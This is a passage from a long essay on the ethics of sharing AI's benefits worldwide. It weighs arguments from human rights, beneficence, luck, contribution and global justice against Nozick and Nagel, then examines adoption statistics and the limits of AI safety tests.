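The second premise is easy to establish, since one person in ten lives on less than the equivalent of $3 a day and over a billion people lack access to essential goods and services. The third is much harder for AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that many standard uses of AI may not yet be necessary for fulfilling human rights. They argue instead that technology is often the best feasible means of fulfilling them, and cite studies in which mobile phones helped people in low-income countries earn a living, learn and get health information. They add that rights can expand as technology improves, because what counts as a decent life depends partly on the era.

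A critic can reply that people have a right to health, not to AI. If spending $100 on bed nets would protect a child better than spending it on a year of AI medical advice, the child has a claim to the nets. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that aid comes with conditions and distortions, and that reforming institutions can take decades, while technology can sometimes bypass both problems. This is plausible for weather forecasts sent to a phone, but less so for a chatbot that recommends a drug that the patient's clinic doesn't have.

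This argument covers only people with unmet needs, and their claim ends once those needs are met (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe it as "capped"). Who has the duty to meet them depends on one's theory of human rights. On an institutionalist view, the duty falls first on a person's own state, then on wealthier states and others able to help. On an interactionist view, it falls directly on everyone, including "technologists", a term that here covers the executives, investors and policymakers who control a technology as well as its engineers. But the duty to provide goods is imperfect, which means that those who have it have some choice about how to fulfil it.

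### Large benefits at a small cost

The second argument appeals to beneficence, the duty to do good for others. Sharing an advanced technology widely would do an enormous amount of good, and those who control it can often share it with little sacrifice. It is wrong to pass up an extraordinary good that requires little sacrifice, so they ought to share the technology. A stricter version relies on act consequentialism, the theory that everyone must always bring about the best overall outcome. Many philosophers reject that theory as too demanding, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh prefer the weaker version.

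The duty of beneficence extends beyond basic needs and falls directly on whoever controls the technology, but it is less clear that it covers everyone. Suppose a developer has $50 million to provide access to an AI medical assistant. It could reach 10 million people in towns at $5 each, or 10,000 people on remote islands at $5,000 each. If everyone would gain equally, the money would do a thousand times as much good in the towns, and beneficence would give the developer no reason to choose the islands. The argument therefore supports a very large total gain more clearly than a gain for every person.

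The argument's most disputed premise is that sharing costs little. Frontier AI is expensive to build, and the people who build it may give up years of their lives. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost should be judged relative to the gain. If wider access cost a company $2 billion a year but gave 500 million people benefits worth $40 each, the cost would be a tenth of the $20 billion gain. They acknowledge that others, including the philosopher Richard Miller, consider the absolute burden on each party, which gains to other people cannot offset. On that view, it matters greatly whether $2 billion would bankrupt the company or take a small part of its profits.

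If investors expect to have to give away most of what an invention earns, they may fund fewer inventions, which may also hurt future users, including the poor. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that any scheme for sharing benefits must preserve a fair return for inventors. The UN Committee notes that companies neglect diseases whose victims cannot pay. It suggests "market entry rewards", which pay a company for successful research without making its income depend on later sales. Such a reward for an AI system that diagnosed a neglected disease could pay the inventor and still keep the price low.

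### The luck of birthplace

The third argument starts from the fact that nobody chooses where to be born. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country. In a country that produces less than $1,000 per person a year, it is almost impossible to earn the average income of a rich country. The argument's moral premise is that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, and that the fortunate have a responsibility to reduce this unfairness. Because access to new technologies strongly affects which countries prosper, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that people should use advanced technology to narrow the gap.

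Philosophers call this view luck egalitarianism. It places the responsibility on states or, in a broader version, on companies and individuals too. People still have a claim to benefit after their basic needs are met, for as long as their prospects differ because of where they were born. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that the argument applies to everyone, but this is only loosely true, because a person born with the best prospects in the world has no complaint about their birthplace and so, on this argument alone, has no claim to benefit from AI.

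The strongest objection is that bad luck need not create a duty. If rain falls on one farm and misses the next, it does not follow that the first farmer must give the second part of the harvest. Some philosophers think such duties arise only when we have wronged people or share certain institutions with them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that fairness gives us weighty reasons to act even when we have wronged nobody. They offer no further argument for this, and acknowledge that defenders may simply have to insist on it. But they also suggest that the duty may have sources other than luck, and their last two arguments appeal to how people make technology and how the world economy works.

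### The shared stock of knowledge

AI companies rely on binary logic, which earlier mathematicians such as Leibniz and Boole worked out, and on public research, schools and power grids. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call this inheritance the global tree of knowledge and base two arguments on it. The first is that people who draw on a practice that past generations sustained for the common good should make a fair contribution in return, and AI developers draw heavily on science. The second is that everyone who contributes to a joint product should get something back, and almost everyone alive today, including miners, teachers and taxpayers, contributes to advanced technology at least indirectly.

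The American philosopher Robert Nozick had already argued against this kind of reasoning in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines a neighbourhood where 364 other adults set up a public address system and assign each person one day a year to entertain the rest. You sometimes open your window and enjoy the music. After 138 days, your turn comes. Nozick denies that you must give up your day, since you never agreed to the scheme and may prefer a free day to a year of broadcasts. He adds that nobody may throw a book into your house and then demand payment. He concludes that benefiting from language and institutions created by long-forgotten people does not leave us with "a general floating debt" to society.

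Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that Nozick's neighbours benefit passively, while AI developers actively use public knowledge on an industrial scale to create commercial value. They also point out that Nozick was arguing against a debt that others could collect by force, and that fairness could still require a contribution that nobody may compel. The second point is stronger, because the difference between active and passive benefit is not so clear in Nozick's own examples, one of which involves choosing to switch on a radio. An AI developer is more like a neighbour who records the broadcasts and sells them. Many people would think this neighbour owes the performers something, but Nozick could still ask why, if the recordings leave the performers no worse off.

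Nozick's account of wages poses a separate problem for the argument about present contributors. He thinks that voluntary exchange in a market tends to pay people roughly their marginal product, the amount that one more unit of their work adds to total output. Suppose that 1,000 miners supply a chip factory whose output is worth $1 million a day. If one miner stopped work and the factory adjusted as well as it could, output might fall by $20 a day, so the miner would earn about $20 a day. On this view, the factory owes the miner nothing more. Yet if all the miners stopped, the factory might lose the whole $1 million, far more than the $20,000 they earn in total. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that existing wages and taxes reimburse people fairly, and someone could agree with them even if the market worked exactly as Nozick describes. The disagreement would be about whether workers' shares should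 reflect what each adds alone or what they make possible together.

Another doubt is whether people who seem to have contributed nothing, such as fishers on a remote island or infants, are entitled to benefit. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh first reply that if humanity owns the Earth's natural resources in common, as Thomas Paine believed of uncultivated land, then everyone should receive a return on the minerals and energy that go into AI. Their second reply, which does not assume common ownership, is that nobody can trace each person's contribution, so the best practical policy is to include everyone. That justifies paying everyone, but it does not show that everyone is entitled to payment. If a town lost the records of which 950 of its 1,000 residents had built a bridge, it might reasonably pay all 1,000, even though 50 had done nothing to earn it. The second reply is weaker still for infants,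 since we can be sure that they have not contributed. Their claim has to rest on common ownership or on one of the other arguments.

Contributors' claim to benefit is based on reciprocity, so it does not end when their needs are met. How much each person should receive is uncertain, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that people may disagree about it. The duty falls most directly on those who turn the shared knowledge into products.

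### Global institutions and the limits of citizenship

The fifth argument would apply even if AI developers had used nobody else's work:

1. Principles of justice apply to institutions that organise cooperation, coerce people and profoundly affect their lives without their choice.
2. Global economic institutions do all of these things.
3. By any plausible principle of justice, those institutions are unjust.
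4. Those who take part in an unjust system and have the power to improve it share a duty to do so.
5. Sharing the benefits of advanced technology is an effective way to improve it.

Conclusion: those who control advanced technology should share its benefits with everyone.

As evidence of injustice, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite hunger, which affects 650 million people, and stunted growth, which affects 150 million children. They also cite trade rules that often protect industries in rich countries, and the international practice of letting whoever rules a country sell its natural resources. The duty falls first on wealthy states and on those who gain most from global supply chains, but also extends to technology companies with the power to help. The claim lasts as long as the injustice does, which depends on the principle of justice. A principle that requires only a decent minimum would be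 satisfied much sooner than one that requires equal opportunity.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel (2005) argues in *The Problem of Global Justice* that egalitarian justice does not extend beyond the state. A state imposes its laws by force and in its citizens' name. Because citizens must obey those laws and share responsibility for them, they can demand a justification for the inequalities that the laws produce. In his view, nobody can make that demand globally because no world government makes laws in the name of humanity, and relations between countries are a matter of bargaining and humanitarian concern. Lowry (2008), in *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism*, notes that Nagel calls this the "political" approach, in contrast to a "cosmopolitan" one, and that he treats Rawls's theory as a prime example of the political approach.

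Nagel accepts a minimal duty towards people who face starvation or early death from easily preventable disease. He could therefore agree that a Kenyan villager has a claim to an AI system that would save the villager's life. But once the villager's basic needs were met, Nagel would see no injustice in AI making Californians fifty times richer while it made Kenyans only twice as rich.

The political theorist David Miller argues for a similar limit on different grounds. He emphasises that self-governing nations are responsible for the results of their choices. Suppose two equally rich countries get the same AI system. The first spends ten years training its people to use it, the second cuts taxes instead, and the first ends up twice as rich. A rule that equalised their incomes would make the first pay for the second's decision. Miller still thinks that everyone should have a minimum of basic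 rights. His argument is weaker where a country had no real choice, for example because it could not buy chips or afford reliable electricity.

Cosmopolitans reply that borders are as arbitrary as any other accident of birth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Justice* describes their view that a consistent liberal cannot let citizenship determine what people are owed as a matter of justice. Others reject Nagel's choice between full equality and humanitarian aid alone. In *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* (2006), Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel dispute the claim that there is no justice outside the state. They consider bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Labour Organization, and argue that obligations that go beyond humanitarian aid can arise without a world state.

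Nagel argues that global institutions do not create egalitarian duties, because they are not authorised by individuals and do not act in the name of a world citizenry. His critics can reply that imposing rules on people without their authorisation seems to need more justification than imposing rules they have authorised. AI safety standards could test Nagel's view, because WTO rules can press governments to adopt standards that they had little part in writing.

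### What the five arguments establish together

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that the five arguments are collectively robust, though none settles the matter alone. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance of being sound, there would be about a 97 per cent chance that at least one was. But the arguments are not independent, because those from human rights, birthplace and global institutions all depend on the idea that a duty can pass to technology companies when governments fail to act. Without it, people might still have claims against states, but their claims against companies would be much weaker.

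The arguments also differ in how much they would entitle people to. Almost anyone who believes in human rights, including Nagel, can accept that people have a claim to technology that meets their urgent needs. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh want a claim that would hold even in a world without poverty, which depends on the more controversial arguments. So the case for giving everyone enough is considerably stronger than the case for giving everyone a share of whatever AI produces.

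Even Nozick's theory might give everyone a claim to compensation for risk. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he considers three ways to treat actions that might violate other people's rights: forbid them, permit them if the actor compensates anyone actually harmed, or permit them if the actor compensates everyone exposed to the risk. The third option is plausible if exposing people to a risk itself wrongs them, for example by making them afraid. Applied to frontier AI, it would lead to much the same compensation that Bostrom and colleagues propose, and would cover even infants and fishers who contributed nothing. Nozick warns that working out and paying such compensation would be enormously expensive.

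### What inventors may keep

An inventor might accept that other people need a technology and still insist on owning it. Under Nozick's entitlement theory, people may keep whatever they get by voluntarily exchanging things they were entitled to hold. He adds that inventors already do a great deal for others, and that people with less economic ability probably gain more from cooperating with inventors than the inventors gain from them, so he is suspicious of limiting voluntary cooperation in the name of fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* reports his later view that a society may compel people only to respect one another's negative rights, which are rights against interference. On that view, a company could have a moral reason to share AI, but no government could justly force it to.

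Gabriel and Kasirzadeh question whether owning oneself implies owning one's inventions. My ownership of my body mainly concerns me, while a patent on a design bars everyone else from using it. They ask how one person's work could, by itself, place billions of others under such an obligation. A libertarian may answer that inventors who keep a device to themselves take nothing from anyone, since the device would not exist without them. But this is true only until someone else would have invented it, as happened when Palfijn invented the forceps that the Chamberlens had kept secret.

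Human rights law protects inventors but does not give them unlimited control. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General Comment No. 17* (2006) bases authors' rights on the dignity and worth of all persons, and distinguishes them from most intellectual property rights. An AI researcher may therefore have a human right to credit and some return for a discovery, but this does not make a company's patents or trade secrets human rights. In its later comment on science, the Committee says that states must prevent unreasonably high prices for essential medicines, seeds and schoolbooks. Where necessary, states should use compulsory licences, which let others make a patented medicine without the owner's consent. A government might use similar powers for an AI system that became essential to health care, but a patent licence would be of little use without the trained model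 and the chips to run it.

If the case for the Central Claim succeeds, nobody may keep the benefits of an advanced technology entirely to themselves. Returns may still be unequal, but a token share for everyone else is not enough. If an AI system earned $100 billion a year and its developer divided a tenth of that equally among 8 billion people, each person would get $1.25 a year. Dividing all of it would give each person only $12.50, so the developer might do more good by offering services that are cheap to copy than by handing out cash.

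Gabriel and Kasirzadeh consider four ways to deliver the benefits: free or subsidised access, sales at prices that do not exclude many people, government services, and redistribution of profits through schemes such as the Windfall Clause. They do not choose one. The best method depends on the technology and its risks. They doubt that markets alone can deliver the benefits of AI, because many places lack the infrastructure to run it and companies have often neglected products for poorer regions.

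### Whether a safety standard can discharge the duty

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh observe that human rights restrict how people may use a technology and sometimes also give people a claim to receive it. A standard that stops a government from using an unreliable AI system to deny food aid enforces the first kind of duty, a restriction on use, but it doesn't help a family that receives no food aid in the first place.

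The UN Committee divides the right to science into five elements: availability, accessibility, quality, acceptability and freedom of research. It places regulation and certification under quality. A certified AI system for reading heart scans could be of excellent quality and still fail on accessibility because no rural clinic could afford it. The standard would still be useful, since giving the clinic an unsafe system would not fulfil the duty either. But someone would also have to pay for the scanner and train a nurse to use it. Governments are usually responsible for these tasks, and a developer's compliance with a safety test does not ensure that they are done.

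A standard can do more about claims based on risk. If developers owe people compensation for exposing them to danger, a standard that cuts the chance of a disaster from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent also cuts the expected harm, and perhaps the compensation, by a factor of ten. Claims based on need, birthplace or contribution would stay the same size. Better safeguards at an AI laboratory do not, for example, reduce a villager's need for a doctor.

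Safety rules can create new duties. Nozick thinks that people who forbid someone an important and common activity to make themselves safer must compensate that person for the disadvantage. His example is a ban on driving by people with epilepsy. The principle does not cover unusually dangerous activities, so a factory's neighbours need not pay its owner for giving up an exceptionally risky process. If using AI becomes as ordinary as driving, the people protected by a rule that bars others from using it could owe those others compensation.

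A written standard could help with imperfect duties, because these do not specify how much each company should do. Ten developers might all agree that poor clinics should have AI, and each wait for the others to provide it. A standard could require each developer to supply a fixed amount of free computing to public hospitals, and an auditor could check that it did. But this requirement, like a clause on sharing profits, would be separate from any safety test.

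## What safety gives everyone and what it leaves out

Safety standards can secure shared benefits only if safe AI benefits everyone. In one respect it does, because preventing a worldwide catastrophe protects even people who never use AI. Who gets AI's other benefits depends on many things besides safety, including patents, prices and internet access.

### Protection from which nobody can be excluded

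Economists call something a public good if it is non-excludable, meaning nobody can stop others from enjoying it, and non-rivalrous, meaning one person's enjoyment leaves just as much for everyone else. A global public good has both properties worldwide. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war as examples in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. The eradication of smallpox is probably the clearest case. The governments that paid for it could not have withheld the result from countries that paid nothing, and protecting a child in Laos does not reduce the protection of a child in Peru.

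No one can be excluded from the benefit of preventing a worldwide AI catastrophe, and one person's benefit does not reduce another's. But a developer can deny an AI model account to anyone who does not pay or who lives in a country it does not serve. When computing power is short, access is also rivalrous, because a chip working on one user's request is not available for another's. When there is computing power to spare, access is a "club good", like a satellite network. The owner decides who joins, but one member's use does not reduce another's.

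Open-weight models come closer to being public goods, since anyone can download them. But Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* that a model with an open licence can still be out of reach for most people, who lack the data, computing power and expertise to run it well. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which certifies open software and data that serve development goals, has not yet certified any AI systems.

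Much of what people call AI safety is not a global public good. If better testing makes a hospital's chatbot less likely to recommend the wrong dose, only that hospital's patients benefit. The public-good argument therefore applies mainly to dangers that could cross borders and to published knowledge about how to prevent them.

For those dangers, it is a strong argument for common rules. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and reduces the expected worldwide damage from AI by $50 billion. A developer that would bear 1 per cent of the damage saves only $500 million, so it loses money by paying for the safeguard, even though the world gains $49 billion. It may also hope that a rival will pay instead. Blomquist and colleagues call this free-riding and expect markets to supply too little safety because of it. But if a large state's citizens would bear a quarter of the damage, the safeguard saves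 them $12.5 billion, and the state has reason to pay even if no other country contributes. One or two powerful governments might therefore protect everybody, though their standards could mainly serve their own interests.

Safety standards could benefit every person on Earth even if AI does not. Take someone who never uses AI and belongs to the poorest group in the earlier four-group example, with an income of 10. Assume that AI without standards has a 1 per cent chance of leaving her with nothing, and that standards reduce this to 0.1 per cent. Her expected income is 9.9 without the standards and 9.99 with them, so she gains 0.09 from them. But she would have had 10 in a world without AI, so AI leaves her slightly worse off even with the standards.

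### Whether shared benefits require safety

No benefits can last if a disaster destroys civilisation. But safety standards are necessary for lasting benefits only if such a disaster would be certain without them.

Smaller accidents can also deprive people of a technology's benefits. The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan harmed nobody in Germany, but it led Germany to shut eight of its seventeen reactors within months and close the last three in 2023. An AI system that killed patients in Toronto might lead health ministries in Africa to withdraw better systems. Standards that prevent such failures make shared benefits more likely.

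Yet people often benefit from technologies that are not very safe. Cars without seat belts took millions of people to work and many patients to hospital. They also killed some people, so judged strictly by outcomes, they did not benefit everyone. But by that test, safety standards could not ensure that everyone benefits either, because no standard makes a technology perfectly safe.

### What spread forceps and seat belts

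The Chamberlens' forceps show that a useful invention helps few people while its owner keeps it secret. The family hid the instrument in medical bags and under surgical drapes. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report that within a decade of Palfijn's publication in 1723, forceps had become part of standard medical practice, first in Europe and later more widely. Forceps spread through publication, which did not depend on a safety standard.

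A rule requiring surgeons to show their instruments to a licensing body might have made the forceps public sooner, if the body had published what it saw. A test of whether the forceps injured babies would not have been enough, because the Chamberlens could have passed it and kept the design secret. AI developers can likewise pass a safety test without publishing their models, unless the standard also requires disclosure.

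The seat belt is a better case for standards. Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed the three-point belt after noticing that people in simpler belts still hit their heads and twisted their spines. The new belt halved the rate of injury in accidents and raised the odds of surviving a serious crash by a third. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that it has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. They attribute its fast spread to its obvious improvement in safety. The open patent also let rival manufacturers copy it for free.

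Volvo's licence let other firms make the belt, but governments later required carmakers to install belts and people to wear them, so the licence does not deserve credit for all the lives saved. A US federal standard required seat belts in new passenger cars from 1968, so even buyers who would not have paid extra for belts got them. Many people still left them unfastened. The Australian state of Victoria made wearing them compulsory in 1970, and in 1984 New York became the first US state to pass such a law.

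The two also worked better together than either would have alone. If Volvo had charged a $5 royalty per car on its patent, a rule requiring its design in 10 million new cars a year would still have saved lives, but it would also have earned Volvo $50 million a year from its rivals.

Even so, seat belt rules did not give anyone a car. Similarly, an AI standard could put a safeguard into every chatbot on the market, but people without a phone or an internet connection would still get nothing from chatbots.

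### How many people use AI

ITU (2026) estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent of the world's population, use the internet this year, and that 2 billion remain offline. Wang (2026), in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*, reports that 93 per cent of people in high-income countries are online, against 32 per cent in low-income countries. 5G networks cover 86 per cent of people in high-income countries and 4 per cent in low-income ones.

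Lack of network coverage explains only a small part of why 2 billion people are offline. About 97 per cent of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G mobile network, so at least 1.7 billion of those offline could in principle connect. They may lack a phone, money for data, the skills to use the internet or a reason to go online. In low-income countries, only 57 per cent of people aged ten or over own a mobile phone.

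Most people do not use AI, and far fewer use it than use the internet, though estimates vary widely. According to ITHome's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), Microsoft found that 18.8 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide, or about a billion people, used a generative AI product in the second quarter of 2026. The World Bank's *Making AI work* puts the number of monthly users at over 3 billion. Microsoft and the World Bank may be counting different things, since AI now comes built into search engines and messaging apps, and one person can have several accounts.

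Microsoft's figures are more useful for comparing countries than for counting users. InfoQuest's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026) puts generative AI use in the second quarter at 73.3 per cent in the United Arab Emirates, 64.3 per cent in Singapore and 13.4 per cent in Thailand. ITHome's figure of 70.1 per cent for the Emirates is from the previous quarter. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, ranks 21st, at 33.0 per cent.

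These estimates rely in part on activity data from more than a billion Windows devices, which Microsoft adjusts to allow for other devices, according to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). Where most people go online by phone, the estimates depend heavily on that adjustment. Microsoft also adjusts for how many people have internet access, so a country with poor access will tend to get a low estimate partly because of the method.

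Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a different measure with different faults. Its index compares a country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means that use is proportionate. In September 2025, Anthropic reported scores of 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria, which means Singapore had 23 times as much use per working-age person as Nigeria. The index covers only Claude users, and it measures how much they use Claude, not how many of them there are. Four months later, Anthropic reported that India was among the five countries with the most Claude use overall, although its use was still far lower than its population would suggest.

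Anthropic also found that a 1 per cent higher income per person goes with 0.7 per cent more Claude use per person. If that held at every income level, a country ten times as rich as another would use Claude about five times as much per person. Claude use was therefore unequal, but less so than income. Anthropic's January report (2026), based on conversations from November 2025, still found that income accounts well for differences between countries. This is a correlation, and rich countries also have better electricity, faster connections and more office jobs. We cannot tell from the index which of these matters most.

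### Electricity, skills, language, price and ownership

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) shows where people drop out. The figures below are percentages for the countries Microsoft groups as the "Global North" and "Global South", which may not match the World Bank's income groups.

| | "Global North" | "Global South" |
|---|---|---|
| Access to electricity | 98.1 | 88.9 |
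| Internet access | 90.1 | 65.7 |
| Basic digital skills | 70.1 | 48.2 |
| Use of generative AI | 27.5 | 15.4 |

If everyone who uses AI has basic digital skills, then about 39 per cent of skilled people in the first group use it, against 32 per cent in the second. If the second group had as large a share of skilled people as the first, and 32 per cent of them still used AI, its overall rate would rise from 15.4 to 22.4 per cent, closing 7 points of the 12.1-point gap. The calculation is rough, because the figures come from different years and cover different ages. It suggests that electricity, connections and skills account for more than half of the gap, and that something else keeps people who have all three from using AI.

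Language is a likely factor in how much people use AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 80 per cent on a broad knowledge test in Japanese, up from about 50 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the gap with English shrank from 20 percentage points to 9. Microsoft links such improvements to rapid growth in AI use in Japan. It also notes that use in South Korea rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released a model with much better Korean. The timing is consistent with language driving the growth, but Japan also had new national AI policies, and popular features such as image generation arrived in the same period.

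Income alone does not determine how many people in a country use AI. South Africa and Thailand are both upper-middle-income countries, but their rates of use differ. IT-Online, a South African news site, reports that 23.1 per cent of South Africa's working-age population used AI in the first quarter of 2026. Thailand's figure was 12.4 per cent. English, which many South Africans use at work, may explain part of the difference. Language can also affect how well a model's safeguards work, but even a model that was equally safe in every language would attract few users in a language it handled badly.

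Price is a barrier even when companies treat all customers alike. Muğurtay (2024), in *The Janus-Face of Innovation*, criticises developers for charging the same subscription everywhere. A hypothetical $20 monthly subscription would take 0.4 per cent of the income of someone who earns $60,000 a year, but 20 per cent for someone who earns $1,200. Muğurtay adds that the people who pay this price include African workers who label the data that make AI models more reliable. Free versions help, though users still have to pay for a phone, electricity and mobile data.

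The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* adds weak management and institutions to the list of obstacles. It recommends "small AI", meaning affordable systems for particular tasks that suit local languages and needs, rather than trying to build frontier models. A tool that identifies cassava disease from a photograph could be much cheaper to run than a general chatbot and more useful to a farmer. People would still need to maintain the tool, and the farmer would need a supplier with the right treatment.

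Figures on AI use don't show who owns the developers. Suppose a hospital in Zambia pays a US developer $10,000 a year for an AI system that saves it $15,000. The hospital gains $5,000, and the developer keeps what remains of the $10,000 after costs. If competition forced the price down to $2,000, the hospital would gain $13,000 from the same system with the same safety record. The low American ranking in AI use is also a poor measure of how much Americans gain, because those who own shares in the developers profit from customers in Singapore and Dubai.

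Muğurtay cites a UN Development Programme projection that Africa will receive only 10 per cent of the prosperity that AI creates by 2030, and treats it as a sign of deepening inequality. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people, so 10 per cent would be about half of an equal share. But Africa now produces around 3 per cent of the world's output. If the projection were right, AI would raise African incomes relative to those elsewhere, so it is poor evidence of deepening inequality.

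### Differences within rich countries

Access is also uneven within rich countries, though it may be evening out faster there. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* reports that adoption varies by state and county. Anthropic estimates that Claude use per person would become equal across US states in two to five years if the recent trend continued. It finds no such convergence between countries.

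Easy access to AI does not protect people from losing income to it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that US employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear fall in total headcount. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

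The Canadian result suggests that a weak job market could explain some of what looks like an effect of AI. The evidence is too mixed to say how many young people AI has harmed. Still, a graduate who cannot find a first programming job may be worse off than before chatbots existed, even while using a safe, free one every day. No safety test would detect this loss, because the chatbot would be working as intended.

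### Whether markets will spread the benefits

Perhaps nobody needs to plan how AI's benefits will be shared. A frontier model is expensive to train but cheap to offer to one more user, so developers have good reason to seek customers everywhere. Competition pushes prices down, and older models become cheaper still. On this view, AI will reach poor people mostly because companies want to sell it to them, as happened with mobile phones.

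Solid evidence supports the argument. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) found that more than 1.2 billion people had used AI in under three years, and that it spread faster than the internet or the smartphone. Cheap models can also reach people whom expensive ones miss. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* cites the spread of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer's low-cost AI, in Africa as a sign of this. Muğurtay also thinks DeepSeek's price makes it attractive to developing countries, but warns that the model avoids political questions or gives answers that match Chinese official narratives.

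Markets can spread a technology's benefits even to people who never use it. Robert Jensen's 2007 study of fishing in the Indian state of Kerala, one of the phone studies that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite, found that when mobile coverage reached the coast, fishers began to call ahead from their boats to find out which market was short of fish. Their profits rose by about 8 per cent, and consumers, with or without phones, paid about 4 per cent less. If AI lowers the cost of growing food or checking medicines, people without access to it may gain in the same way.

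Markets spread phones with help from governments, which allocated the radio spectrum and often subsidised rural coverage. Markets have also been slow to reach the poorest people. The share of people online rose from 74 to 76 per cent over the past year. At that rate, connecting everyone would take another twelve years, and the last people to connect are usually the hardest to reach.

Whether AI use is converging depends on the measure. The table combines the latest figures with earlier ones from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026). The first two columns are percentages of the working-age population.

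| Period | "Global North" | "Global South" | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9 | 13.1 | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8 | 16.2 | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft emphasises the growing difference in use between the richer and poorer groups, but the ratio has hardly changed. Use in the poorer group rose by 3.1 points in about a year. At that rate, it would reach the richer group's present level in roughly four years. A defender of markets could fairly call this a delay rather than an exclusion, but a delay matters if early users gain a lasting advantage. The average for billions of people can also rise while the poorest among them get nothing.

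If the market argument is right, the ratio should fall well below 1.75 as models get cheaper, and it should fall in low-income countries without large subsidies as well as in middle-income Asia. If prices kept falling while use in the poorest countries levelled off, that would count against the argument, because something other than the price of AI would be holding people back. Four readings over about a year are not enough to tell which is happening.

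Figures on use could not settle the question, because people can use AI without gaining from it and can gain from other people's use. A better test would give free phones, data and AI advice to 100 districts chosen at random from 200 similar farming districts. After three years, researchers would compare harvests, incomes and food prices in both groups, including among households without phones. If the unsubsidised districts had gained nearly as much as the subsidised ones, and both had done better than similar places where AI was unavailable, markets would have spread much of the benefit. If only the subsidised districts had gained, safe and cheap AI would not have been enough to spread the benefits.

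## Whether a system that passes a safety test is safe for everyone

Safety standards protect everyone only if the systems that pass are safe for everyone who uses them. A pass shows only that a system stayed within a chosen limit when testers, posing as an imagined user, asked it certain questions in certain languages and checked the answers for the harms on their list. If they asked 1,000 questions in English about fraud and weapons, the result is little evidence that the system is safe for a Wolof-speaking teenager with a question about malaria.

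### What a pass depends on

Anthropic publishes a "system card" of test results with each new model. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model responded harmlessly 94.67 per cent of the time without added instructions and 99.53 per cent of the time with the safety instructions used on Anthropic's own website, so it failed about eleven times as often without them. Without those instructions, it would pass a test that allowed a 6 per cent failure rate but fail one that allowed 5 per cent. A start-up that builds a health app on the model has to write good safety instructions of its own, or its users will be less safe than Anthropic's. Both failure rates probably overstate the danger, because Anthropic grades strictly and ran these tests without some of its usual safeguards.

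Results also depend on the length of the conversation tested. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that the bare version of another model, Claude Opus 5, gave a harmless response to 99.28 per cent of single requests that suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm. In longer conversations on the same subject, it behaved appropriately throughout in only 69 per cent of cases. The longer test is stricter because one poor reply can spoil a whole conversation, but people in distress often write more than one message.

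Testers must also decide who the user is. On its website, Anthropic instructs Claude to refer people with eating disorders to the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, an American charity. That advice is useful to someone in Ohio, but someone in Lagos needs a different helpline.

### How an average hides a gap

Suppose 95 per cent of a chatbot's use is in languages where it fails 1 per cent of the time, and 5 per cent is in languages where it fails 20 per cent of the time. Its overall failure rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 per cent, so it passes a standard with a 2 per cent limit. Yet speakers of the less-used languages face twenty times the risk, and slightly more than half of all failures happen to them. If the developer halved the failure rate in the main languages to 0.5 per cent, the rate in the others could rise from 20 to 30.5 per cent before the chatbot exceeded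 the limit.

An average weighted by use can also improve because people the system serves badly stop using it. If poor answers drove away half the speakers of the less-used languages, the overall failure rate would fall to about 1.5 per cent without any change to the chatbot.

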